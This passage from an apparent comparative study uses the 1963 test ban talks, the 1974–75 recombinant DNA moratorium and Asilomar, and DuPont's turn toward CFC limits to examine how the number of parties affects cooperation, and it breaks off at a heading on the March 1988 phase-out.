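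In models of repeated cooperation, parties keep their agreement because they fear such a response. In 1961 that fear did not deter the Soviet government, which believed it was behind and wanted to test. The American tests did not restore restraint either, and the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962 (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

### The dispute over inspections

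The positions on annual inspections in the Soviet Union moved as follows:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | Routine inspection of unidentified events | A veto over each inspection |
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 and January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
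| July 1963 | No number put forward | None |

By February 1963 the two sides were four or five inspections apart. Kennedy had privately authorised his chief arms-control official, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

The number of inspections mattered because inspectors would see only a sample of the unidentified events. The American figure of 20 came from the idea of checking a fifth of these events, which implies about 100 a year. If a government hid five tests among 100 such events and inspectors chose at random, 20 inspections would have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one test. The chance would fall to 31 per cent with seven inspections and 14 per cent with three. Inspectors who reached a test site might still find no proof, but intelligence reports could help them choose sites better than at random.

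The fall from 20 to 7 inspections was partly due to better science. American researchers reported in 1962 that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than earlier estimates implied. If the true number was 35 instead of 100, seven inspections would cover a fifth of them, the same share as 20 inspections out of 100.

The Americans and Soviets also disagreed about what to settle first. Before agreeing on a quota of inspections, the Americans wanted to settle how large an area a team could search, who would choose the site and how soon the team could get there. Soviet negotiators insisted on agreeing on the quota first and refused to discuss these details. Jacobson and Stein report that this made many American officials doubt that haggling over numbers would achieve anything.

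Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to think so, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would also have discovered the country's relative weakness. Inspections that reassured the Americans would have revealed what he wanted to hide, and a compromise on their number could not remove that conflict.

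### From three powers to eighteen

The Geneva conference ended on 29 January 1962 without agreement even on a closing statement. In March the talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight that belonged to neither alliance. France never took its seat. The three nuclear powers had their own test-ban subcommittee, which met 18 times in its first months, according to a United Nations report.

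The three nuclear powers did no better at negotiating a ban on all tests by themselves than with seventeen parties in the new committee, which suggests that large numbers were not the obstacle. The three had already failed to agree in more than three years of talks before the committee was formed, and their subcommittee failed too. The Americans and Soviets began private talks in January 1963, and the British joined later, but the talks deadlocked in under three weeks.

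The eight newcomers' delegates had expected the Americans to ask for five inspections, close to the middle of the two positions, and some of them drafted compromises with Britain's encouragement. Jacobson and Stein describe how the American and Soviet governments discouraged the drafts, apparently by applying pressure in the delegates' capitals, and the eight held back. The newcomers did not veto an agreement, but they lacked the power to bring one about.

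They did change how the two main powers behaved. Each now had an audience to win over, and Soviet delegates used the public sessions to accuse the West of going back on its word. Western governments used the committee to present two draft treaties on 27 August 1962, one banning all tests and the other banning all but underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both, but eleven months later the second became the basis of the Moscow treaty.

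Informal hints through private channels can help two governments explore a bargain, but they can also leave each with a different idea of what the other has offered. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year, believing that this would satisfy the Americans. He said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four. Dean denied it and said that he had always spoken of eight to ten. But Soviet delegates also claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told a Soviet scientist that a small quota would open the way to agreement, and the Americans never denied that conversation. Khrushchev later said that he felt betrayed, having already persuaded his colleagues that one concession would be enough.

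### Ten days in Moscow

Private messages also restarted the talks. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint letter to Khrushchev. The British had urged this step, and the Americans took it without much enthusiasm. More letters followed, and on 8 June Khrushchev agreed to receive senior negotiators in Moscow. Two days later Kennedy announced the meeting in a speech that called for better relations and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests.

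W. Averell Harriman led the American delegation and Lord Hailsham, the minister for science, led the British. They met Khrushchev on 15 July. *197. Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman's report of the meeting, shows that Khrushchev quickly ended the old dispute over inspections by refusing to accept even one. He compared American assurances about spying to those of a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. But he was ready to sign a ban on testing in three environments, which needed no inspectors. Harriman and Hailsham had instructions to try for a full ban first, but they soon gave up.

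Most of the remaining work was drafting. Two days into the talks, the drafting committee had three Americans, one Briton, and a Soviet diplomat with five colleagues, according to a telegram in the Office of the Historian's *199. Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. The committee worked from the Western draft of the previous August and made two main changes. The Soviet side insisted on removing an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. In return, the Western powers got a treaty that was easier to amend, and they hoped to restore the exception later. The negotiators then spent two days on a clause that let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but settled for a promise to consult about it.

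The partial ban was easier to agree on because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Each side could check the other from outside its borders, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit foreign inspectors and the United States did not have to trust Soviet statements. Both could keep developing weapons by testing underground. This explains why the three governments could write the treaty so quickly once they wanted it, but not why the Soviet Union accepted a partial ban in 1963 after refusing Western offers of one in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

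### Why the Soviet position changed in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty. It frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and led them to take up the test ban again in their letters. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, as recalling that Kennedy became "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". The two leaders first tried again for a full ban, and both gave some ground on inspections that winter, but not enough to reach an agreement. The crisis probably made them more eager to sign a treaty, but did not determine what kind.

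Fear of fallout helps to explain what they signed. In May 1963, 34 American senators sponsored a resolution for a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the oceans, noting that the United States could already monitor such tests without inspectors. But public alarm had been strong for years, including those when the talks failed. It also did not always lead people to support restraint. In July 1961, two years after radioactive deposits were discovered in American wheat and milk, a Gallup poll found Americans in favour of testing by two to one.

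The break with China fits the timing better. Khrushchev said that Chinese opposition was one reason he had not offered more inspections earlier in 1963. By July he had much less to lose. The Soviet party published its grievances against the Chinese party the day before the Moscow talks opened, while a Chinese delegation was in the city. Harriman came to believe that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China, and Foreign Minister Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account after China's first test. Khrushchev himself revealed little. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where it was and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing. The evidence for this explanation is therefore the timing and what others said about his motives.

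Khrushchev was more open about a less dramatic reason, telling Harriman and Hailsham that there had already been enough tests and hardly any need for more. As far as Western governments knew, the Soviet Union had tested nothing since finishing a long series in December 1962. Giving up atmospheric testing would have been a much greater sacrifice in the summer of 1961. The Senate's reaction must also have made it plain that a full ban with three inspections would never pass, so it no longer made sense to wait for one.

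These causes worked together, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects. The break with China and the completed tests best explain when the agreement was reached, while the fear of fallout best explains its terms.

### What the small number contributed

The number of parties stayed at three throughout, and a number that small may have been necessary for agreement without being enough to guarantee it. The clearest sign is how the Moscow negotiators dealt with France. The Soviet draft named France as a party, although no French representative was present. Harriman objected, and Khrushchev agreed at the first meeting to remove the name. A treaty that required French consent would have failed, since President de Gaulle refused to sign even when Kennedy hinted at help with weapons in return. Chinese consent was no more likely. The three agreed quickly partly because they left both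 governments out of the negotiations.

Talks among three powers were also easier to keep secret. Kennedy feared that a leak would ruin the chance of agreement, so he let only six officials outside the White House read the cables from Moscow, and he met them each evening during the talks. Restricting the cables would have been much harder with seventeen delegations reporting home.

The number of parties had less effect on how easily tests could be detected. The instruments that detected the Soviet explosion in September 1961 would have detected a test by anyone else. The three governments could detect each other's tests well in the air but poorly underground, and they reached agreement only where they could detect them well. Within this case, the outcome varied with ease of detection, while the number of parties stayed the same.

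The count of three governments also leaves out many people who could block an agreement. Jacobson and Stein found that each American agency involved could in practice stop a proposal about the control system or insist on its own version. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed the full ban. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff found at most 57 senators in favour of it, ten short of the two-thirds that a treaty needs. Khrushchev had to answer to his own military and party.

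### Whether Britain was a third party

Britain had its own weapons and its own reasons for wanting a ban, and it could bargain over whether to join the moratorium. In August 1958 Eisenhower agreed to give Macmillan information on weapon design, which helped ensure that Britain joined. Macmillan then did much to keep the talks going. He urged Eisenhower to extend the moratorium in 1960 and pressed Kennedy to approach Khrushchev again in 1963.

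James Goodby, an American official who worked on the test ban, described a more discreet British role in an interview for ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats. When Goodby wanted Kennedy to hear an idea, he gave it to the British embassy, which sent it to London, and Macmillan then put it to the president. Goodby also said that he and a colleague took the partial treaty through five drafts with the British before the US Defense Department saw it. He was describing his own achievements and may have made the process sound neater than it was, but Jacobson and Stein's account also shows the British repeatedly pushing the Americans toward compromise.

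Even so, the bargaining was in substance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with Britain as an influential adviser to the Americans and sometimes a go-between. Britain carried out its tests at American sites, and the two Western governments jointly made most proposals on the control organisation. At the Moscow talks, Kennedy arranged for the Americans to lead, and Hailsham had instructions to follow them. The inspection dispute had only two positions, and a British compromise could not succeed unless both Washington and Moscow accepted it.

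If so, the test ban was negotiated between two parties, the smallest possible group and the size at which players in the experiments cooperated most. Yet the two took nearly five years to agree on banning the tests that both could monitor, and they failed to agree on the rest.

### Signature and ratification

After the three foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow, Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval, which opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have blocked. Kimball and Boese describe how he won the Chiefs' support by promising an extensive programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed, and more money for the weapons laboratories. The government also promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and Kennedy ratified it on 7 October.

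## Peer pressure and shared funding among the first recombinant DNA laboratories

No government signed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody checked whether laboratories followed it. It had no equivalent of the monitoring posts that test-ban negotiators argued over. Its organisers nevertheless reported that everyone complied. Whether this was because the field was small depends on how many laboratories could have broken the moratorium and what they would have lost by doing so.

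### From one postponed experiment to a general pause

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was the first to hold back, and it did so alone. In 1971 Berg, a biochemist, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, might carry a cancer-causing gene into the human population. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues, and most of them were also critical. He postponed the experiment by the end of the year. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join the two kinds of DNA, but she sterilised the resulting molecules instead of putting them into bacteria.

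A laboratory that held back on its own could lose its lead to its neighbours, and a joint pause would reduce that risk. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows how Berg's decision to give up his tumour-virus experiment left an opening for Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). By March 1973 Cohen and Boyer had combined genes from two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, and made the result multiply in *E. coli*. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg heard about it only afterward and was upset that his group had lost its priority. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, and Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors. They had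 broken no promise, because neither had done the experiment that Berg gave up.

Boyer described the first of these experiments in June 1973 at a Gordon conference, one of a series of informal summer meetings in New England. Two scientists from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the participants took about half an hour to decide to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also chose, by a smaller majority, to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. They decided to call for a pause and an international meeting.

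The pause they announced in July covered only new antibiotic resistance and toxins in bacteria, and DNA from animal viruses. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the signers exempted plasmids with combinations of resistance that already existed in nature, and asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" plans to join other animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow had done. Yi considers Morrow's experiment a catalyst for the moratorium, yet experiments of that kind could continue. David Baltimore, one of the signers, later explained in an interview that Grace quotes that the arguments about those experiments were vaguer, and that a stronger line on them would have made the whole statement harder to accept.

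### How many laboratories could do the work

By the summer of 1974, roughly a handful of laboratories had copied foreign DNA in bacteria. The leading ones were three at Stanford and Boyer's in San Francisco. A year later, in *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen still referred to only "several laboratories" that had taken up the method.

Many more could have started soon, although nobody seems to have counted them. Berg said that the simplified method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, reports that scientists kept telephoning him in 1973 to ask for the materials. Some described alarming experiments, and he found that they had not thought about the dangers at all. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was already working on one of the deferred types of experiment when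 the call for a pause appeared. Berg invited scientists from 13 countries to Asilomar, and they were only the elite of a larger profession.

The growing number of capable people was itself a reason for the pause. Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace quotes, thought that leading scientists had held "a virtual monopoly" on the technique and became uneasy when it reached people without exceptional skill. In 1972 and early 1973, when fewer laboratories could do the work, there was no joint pause, and Cohen and Boyer moved ahead while Berg held back. The moratorium came as more laboratories were becoming capable, so a small number of them cannot explain its timing.

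### Conditions on plasmids and viruses

For a while, a few laboratories did control the essential materials. Boyer's was a major source of *Eco*RI, an enzyme that cuts DNA so as to leave "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut in the same way. Cohen had pSC101, a plasmid that could carry foreign DNA into *E. coli*. The memorandum *Self-Regulation re* (1974), which Cohen evidently wrote a month after the call for a pause, describes pSC101 as the only carrier known to be suitable for almost a year. Anyone who wanted it had to accept three conditions:

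- not to use it to put DNA from tumour viruses, or from viruses that cause human disease, into bacteria;
- not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature;
- not to pass the plasmid on to other laboratories.

The first two conditions resemble the restrictions that Berg's committee later asked everyone to accept. Cohen knew of no recipient who had broken the agreement, though he admitted that he could not enforce it once he had sent out the plasmid. He was also arguing that scientists did not need outside regulation, so he had reason to present their behaviour favourably. Still, the arrangement shows how concentration can help without any agreement among rivals, because the only supplier of an essential material can set terms for everybody until someone develops an alternative.

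A similar attempt with viruses went less well. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. The hybrids could reproduce on their own, and he was reluctant to share them unless recipients agreed to take precautions. At a meeting in August 1971, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and then director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted Lewis and threatened to complain to the head of the NIH, to the journal *Science* and to Congress. Lewis sent samples the next month. The NIH later approved his idea of making recipients sign an agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not comply. Scientists in this small community could use their reputations to oppose restraint, as Watson did, as well as to press for it.

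### Why laboratories kept to the pause

The small number of laboratories helped most clearly when Berg needed signatures. None of the seven scientists at the April meeting was a plasmid specialist. According to an account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen feared that they would single out his kind of research and threatened to write a letter of his own. Berg then invited him to sign, and eventually invited Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis as well. Cohen also influenced the terms. *Memorandum from Stanley N. Cohen to Paul Berg* proposed adding toxin genes to the restrictions, but opposed a limit on putting resistance plasmids into species that normally carried them. The published version largely followed him on both points. Because there were only four leading laboratories, Berg could bring all their heads into the agreement and let them object beforehand, which he could hardly have done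 with forty.

Other scientists had to decide whether to follow the call for a pause. Curtiss sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum to molecular biologists around the world, promising to stop his own experiments, and such a public promise is hard to break unnoticed. Cohen's memorandum of August 1974 mentions "very substantial peer group pressures" since the call. That same month Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, told the director of the NIH in *DNA Biohazards* (Lederberg, 1974) that scientists already responded to social sanctions and had absorbed many of these concerns. He disliked the claim that self-regulation was new to science, because it implied that scientists had been irresponsible before, and he feared that it would encourage a "smothering blanket" of rules.

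The way scientists earn credit probably helped too. Fredrickson explains that they must publish a full report and let others confirm it before they can claim a discovery. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment would therefore have had to reveal it to gain anything from it. This partly made up for the lack of inspection, but a laboratory could have begun early and published after the pause ended, and a military laboratory would not have needed to publish.

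The Academy and the journals gave the request more authority. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want it to look like a private letter from a few scientists to their colleagues, so the Academy made Berg's group an official committee. The draft dwelt on the signers' sacrifice, and the Academy's reviewers turned it into an appeal to scientists everywhere. Three leading journals published it. *Nature* dropped a word by mistake, which led the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson to believe that the Americans wanted to ban his long-standing research.

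Funding pressure played little visible part in the American pause. The NIH did not threaten to withhold grants from scientists who ignored the pause, though its director promised to act promptly on the committee's recommendations the day Berg announced them. American scientists could guess that their main funder would soon be involved. In France, a government research agency imposed a similar pause through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974, so the moratorium was not purely voluntary everywhere.

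Grace and the National Library of Medicine both describe compliance as universal. Grace relies on a statement by Berg and Singer, who helped organise the effort and had no inspectors to tell them of breaches. It is safer to conclude that no violation came to light, which is still impressive for a rule that many scientists disliked and no authority enforced in most countries.

### The meeting at Asilomar

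Baltimore opened the conference on 24 February 1975 by warning the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Three working groups had prepared recommendations. The plasmid group's report was long and strict. The animal virus group had misunderstood its deadline and wrote two pages on the Sunday night before the meeting. Its report included a dissent from Lewis, who wanted tighter precautions. On the second day Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, demanded an end to it without the plasmid group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

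Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, offered a way out of the dispute by urging his colleagues to design bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. By the next morning, some participants had designed a safer virus on paper. Like underground testing under the 1963 test ban, this gave the parties a way to continue much of what they wanted to do. Having such a way to continue is one of the rival explanations for the agreement, and it would have been as useful to a large field as to a small one.

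On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the legal consequences that might follow if someone fell ill. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and workers' compensation, and said the secretary of labor, who was responsible for workplace safety, might have the final say over the scientists' experiments. The scientists preferred rules from the NIH, which already paid for their work. Brenner had also warned that doing nothing would invite legislation. The organisers spent that night writing their proposals, and the next day only four or five people voted against the proposals.

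Berg later gave two accounts of what changed people's minds. In one interview he called the lawyers' session the turning point, but he also thought that Brenner's safer organisms had "turned people around a lot". Both may be true, but even the chairman had difficulty choosing between them, which is a reason to be cautious with any list of causes that participants drew up years later.

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment. The middle one required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

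Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90 per cent of the money for research, and that the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also agreed to follow its rules. A funder with 90 per cent of the total gives the market for research money an HHI of at least 8,100, however many laboratories it supports. This concentration among funders differs from the kind usually credited at Asilomar. A dominant funder could have held hundreds of laboratories to the guidelines, but that does not explain why they observed the earlier moratorium. Companies, which did not depend on NIH grants, followed the rules for other reasons.

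### Field size in Grace's case study

Grace's 2015 study is the source to turn to for the claim that the field's size mattered. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to learn whether early efforts to make artificial intelligence safe had a successful precedent. The eleven factors that Grace collected are:

- the cooperation of funders;
- the presence of journalists;
- the scientific nature of the questions;
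- a programme that covered research as well as risks;
- legal liability;
- the threat of legislation;
- commercial involvement;
- the earlier conference on tumour viruses, also at Asilomar, in January 1973;
- fiction, mainly *The Andromeda Strain*;
- the size of the field;
- the political mood of the time.

The evidence for several of these factors comes from interviews with organisers or from detailed histories. The only evidence for field size is a remark by Martin Rees, which Grace reports in a single sentence as something he "suspects". In the summary, Grace drops the hedge and writes that the small field made it easier to organise anything.

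Rees was not at Asilomar and made the remark in 2003. He did not compare the biology of 1975 with a larger field that had tried and failed to agree. Even the comparison he did make cannot show how much size mattered, because he also blamed fiercer competition. His suspicion may well be right, and Berg's recruitment of the four leading laboratories fits it better than anything Rees offered. But a reader who finds "size of field" on a list of eleven factors could easily mistake his suspicion for a finding.

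### Criticism of control by a small group

The small number of people involved also drew the sharpest criticism of Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the panel, told them they were "not competent" to weigh the risks and benefits, because that was a decision for society. Krimsky later pointed out that the health sciences had little representation and environmental groups had none. Anderson complained that few of those present had ever handled dangerous germs.

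Many of the people deciding also stood to gain from the research. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists readily saw the danger in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he might have found reasons not to worry if he had been using the technique himself. Yi also identifies a commercial interest that few participants mentioned in public. Berg and Morrow already knew about Stanford's patent application when the conference met.

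Berg and Baltimore, two of the organisers, defended the meeting. Berg thought that the journalists, who made up more than a tenth of those present, kept it from looking like a secret arrangement. Both men believed that it succeeded because the organisers confined it to scientific questions and left out the ethics of altering human genes and the danger of biological weapons. Even Krimsky conceded that the organisers might have lost control of the issues if they had invited a wider group, though critics objected to that very control. The smaller group probably found it easier to agree, partly because it left out people who would have asked for something else.

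A second complaint concerns pressure inside the group. Cohen recalled an "almost religious fervor" and said people who disagreed were afraid to say so. Boyer remembered accusations and shouting, and called the week disgusting. Members of the plasmid group were angry that the organisers had overlooked much of their work. The organisers refused to publish the plasmid group's report in full because it might look like a minority opinion. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who favoured caution, thought the final text differed in important ways from the one participants had voted on.

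The open dissent is evidence against the charge of intimidation, at least in its extreme form. Watson, Lederberg and Cohen all voted no in front of everyone, and participants repeatedly challenged the draft from the floor. But Watson and Lederberg had Nobel prizes and Cohen led the field, so they had little to lose by being unpopular. Anderson voted yes despite his criticism, because he had not had time to consider the issues. If others also voted yes reluctantly, the consensus was weaker than it looked. Peer pressure could help a small community maintain a pause, but it could also make members less willing to say that the terms were wrong.

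### Whether a longer pause would have held

The moratorium lasted seven months. The signers had promised a meeting early in 1975, so people who complied could expect a decision soon, and they could do other recombinant DNA experiments while they waited. Grace doubts that the scientists could have halted the whole field indefinitely. That would have been a "vast sacrifice", and their success with a much smaller one is little evidence that they could have made it. Grace also notes that many participants wanted to resume their experiments and that some opposed any limit on research on principle.

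Support was already weakening by the time of the conference. Watson had turned against the pause within months of signing, and later said he had been depressed because he could not tell when his experiments could start. If the conference had ended without an agreement, the organisers would have had to ask for more time while one of their most famous signers campaigned against them. Still, the participants agreed to keep deferring a few of the most dangerous experiments. Other experiments had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories, so for Watson a pause of months became a delay of about two years.

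The NIH did not relax the main restrictions until the end of 1978, so scientists accepted burdensome limits for almost four years after Asilomar. However, their main funder backed this longer restraint, and most research could proceed under it. Even so, Yi reports that researchers at UCSF broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, when a laboratory that waited could lose a valuable product as well as the credit for a discovery.

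## Profit from restraint among the CFC producers

Commercial rivalry strained the rules on recombinant DNA, but among CFC producers it eventually helped bring about an agreement. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits on CFCs for about twelve years and then supported them, partly because it expected to earn more from the replacements. A few companies dominated the industry throughout, so their small number cannot by itself explain why DuPont changed its position.

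### How concentrated the industry was

Maxwell and Briscoe's count of fewer than half a dozen producers covers only the major ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 companies that reported their output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most important CFCs. One of them, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977, and DuPont's Canadian company was listed separately from DuPont, which leaves 18 producers. Companies in India and the Soviet bloc did not report. The association's rough estimates imply that they made about 16 per cent of the world total in 1981. For the Soviet Union, the association assumed that output had kept growing by 18 per cent a year since 1975.

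In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. CFCs cost a lot to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near large markets, and most customers had far fewer than 18 suppliers to choose from. The European Community made half of the reported CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986 and the United States just under a third, according to figures in McDonald (1989), *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy.

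The most detailed company figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which carried out the Montreal Protocol by giving companies allowances based on what they had produced and imported in 1986. The consumption allowances for CFC-11 in EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) give these shares:

| Company | Allowance (tonnes) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
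| DuPont | 32,054 | 34.9% | 1,215 |
| Allied-Signal | 22,684 | 24.7% | 608 |
| Elf Atochem | 21,740 | 23.6% | 559 |
| LaRoche | 12,696 | 13.8% | 191 |
| Six others | 2,802 | 3.0% | 4 |
| Total | 91,976 | 100% | about 2,580 |

The four largest firms have a combined share of 97 per cent. The HHI of about 2,580 is equivalent to 3.9 equal-sized firms, almost the same as for the invented industry A in the first section.

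Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, so the list includes companies that only imported CFC-11. It also gives some companies under the names of later owners. McDonald's list of American producers includes Pennwalt, Kaiser and Racon, but neither Elf Atochem nor LaRoche. By 1989 the French company Atochem had bought Racon, and its parent, Elf Aquitaine, was trying to buy Pennwalt. Elf Atochem's allowance therefore probably combines those of two companies that were competitors in 1986. Even if the two had been equal in size, counting them separately would still give an HHI of about 2,300.

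DuPont's share of 35 per cent is well below the half of the American market that people usually attribute to it, mainly because CFC-11 was one of its weaker products. EPA's separate production allowances gave DuPont 37 per cent of CFC-11, 44 per cent of CFC-12, 73 per cent of CFC-113 (a solvent for cleaning electronics) and all of CFC-115. Across the five CFCs in the original Montreal Protocol, DuPont had 50 per cent by weight. Counting all five as one market raises the HHI to about 3,490, although the companies are the same.

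### Opposition from 1974 to 1986

Irving Shapiro became DuPont's chairman the year Molina and Rowland published their theory. He was a lawyer who thought companies got better laws by working with the government than by fighting it. He followed that approach on toxic chemicals, but DuPont still resisted rules on CFCs. It joined other chemical companies in funding $3–5 million of academic research, and it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

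In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosol cans, and many other customers followed without waiting for the research. As much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk. The US government banned nearly all aerosol uses in 1978, while most European governments refused to do the same. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban and were left with more factory capacity than they needed. Prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont had to offer large customers heavy discounts.

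DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were either too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. In 1980 EPA proposed to extend regulation beyond aerosols, and DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group of producers and users. The threat of regulation then receded, as new reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

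At the start of the 1980s, the industry already had few major producers, at least one of them with poor margins and some knowledge of the alternatives. It still didn't want limits. A company that replaced CFCs on its own would have lost customers to competitors that kept selling the cheaper product. Each producer could expect to profit from substitutes only if a rule forced the others to give up CFCs too, and such a rule seemed unlikely.

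### Why DuPont supported limits in 1986

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 made regulation likely again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to study the effects of continued growth in CFC production. The industry's shared production figures showed that demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the fall in aerosols. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

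DuPont's senior managers agreed that production should not rise above its existing level. The company waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position, then called for international limits in September 1986. Even a freeze would have encouraged customers to switch to substitutes, because those in growing markets would not rely on a product that might run short.

The substitutes also offered the producers better profits than CFCs, which were a poor business. DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. They would cost more to make, but they required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies could compete. The large producers planned to specialise in different compounds, which would limit competition further. Most customers could afford the higher prices because CFCs were a small part of the cost of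 a refrigerator or an air conditioner. If the chemical made up 1 per cent of a refrigerator's cost, for example, a price five times as high would add 4 per cent to that cost.

An international treaty was also safer for DuPont than an American law. The aerosol ban had shown how much an American producer could lose when its government acted and European governments did not. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC production within about ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol, which required only a 50 percent cut, as an alternative to stricter domestic rules. The company's support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European companies an advantage.

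European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and that it wanted a treaty that would let it take their customers. They reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that would let production keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The European companies had more to lose in the short run, because aerosols still made up over half of the Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that they had the same long-term interest in substitutes as DuPont. If so, having few large producers in the industry did not help the European companies see it. The producers belonged to the same trade bodies and pooled their production figures, yet they still misjudged one another's motives.

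In enforcing the treaty, EPA then in effect divided the market for the American producers, discouraged new entrants and punished cheats, all of which cartels struggle to do themselves. Only companies that had made or imported CFCs in 1986 received the original allowances, which EPA reduced in stages. A new producer had to obtain allowances from an existing holder, and every kilogram over the limit was a separate violation. Congress saw that a restricted supply would raise prices and imposed a tax to recover some of the extra revenue.

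### The phase-out decision of March 1988

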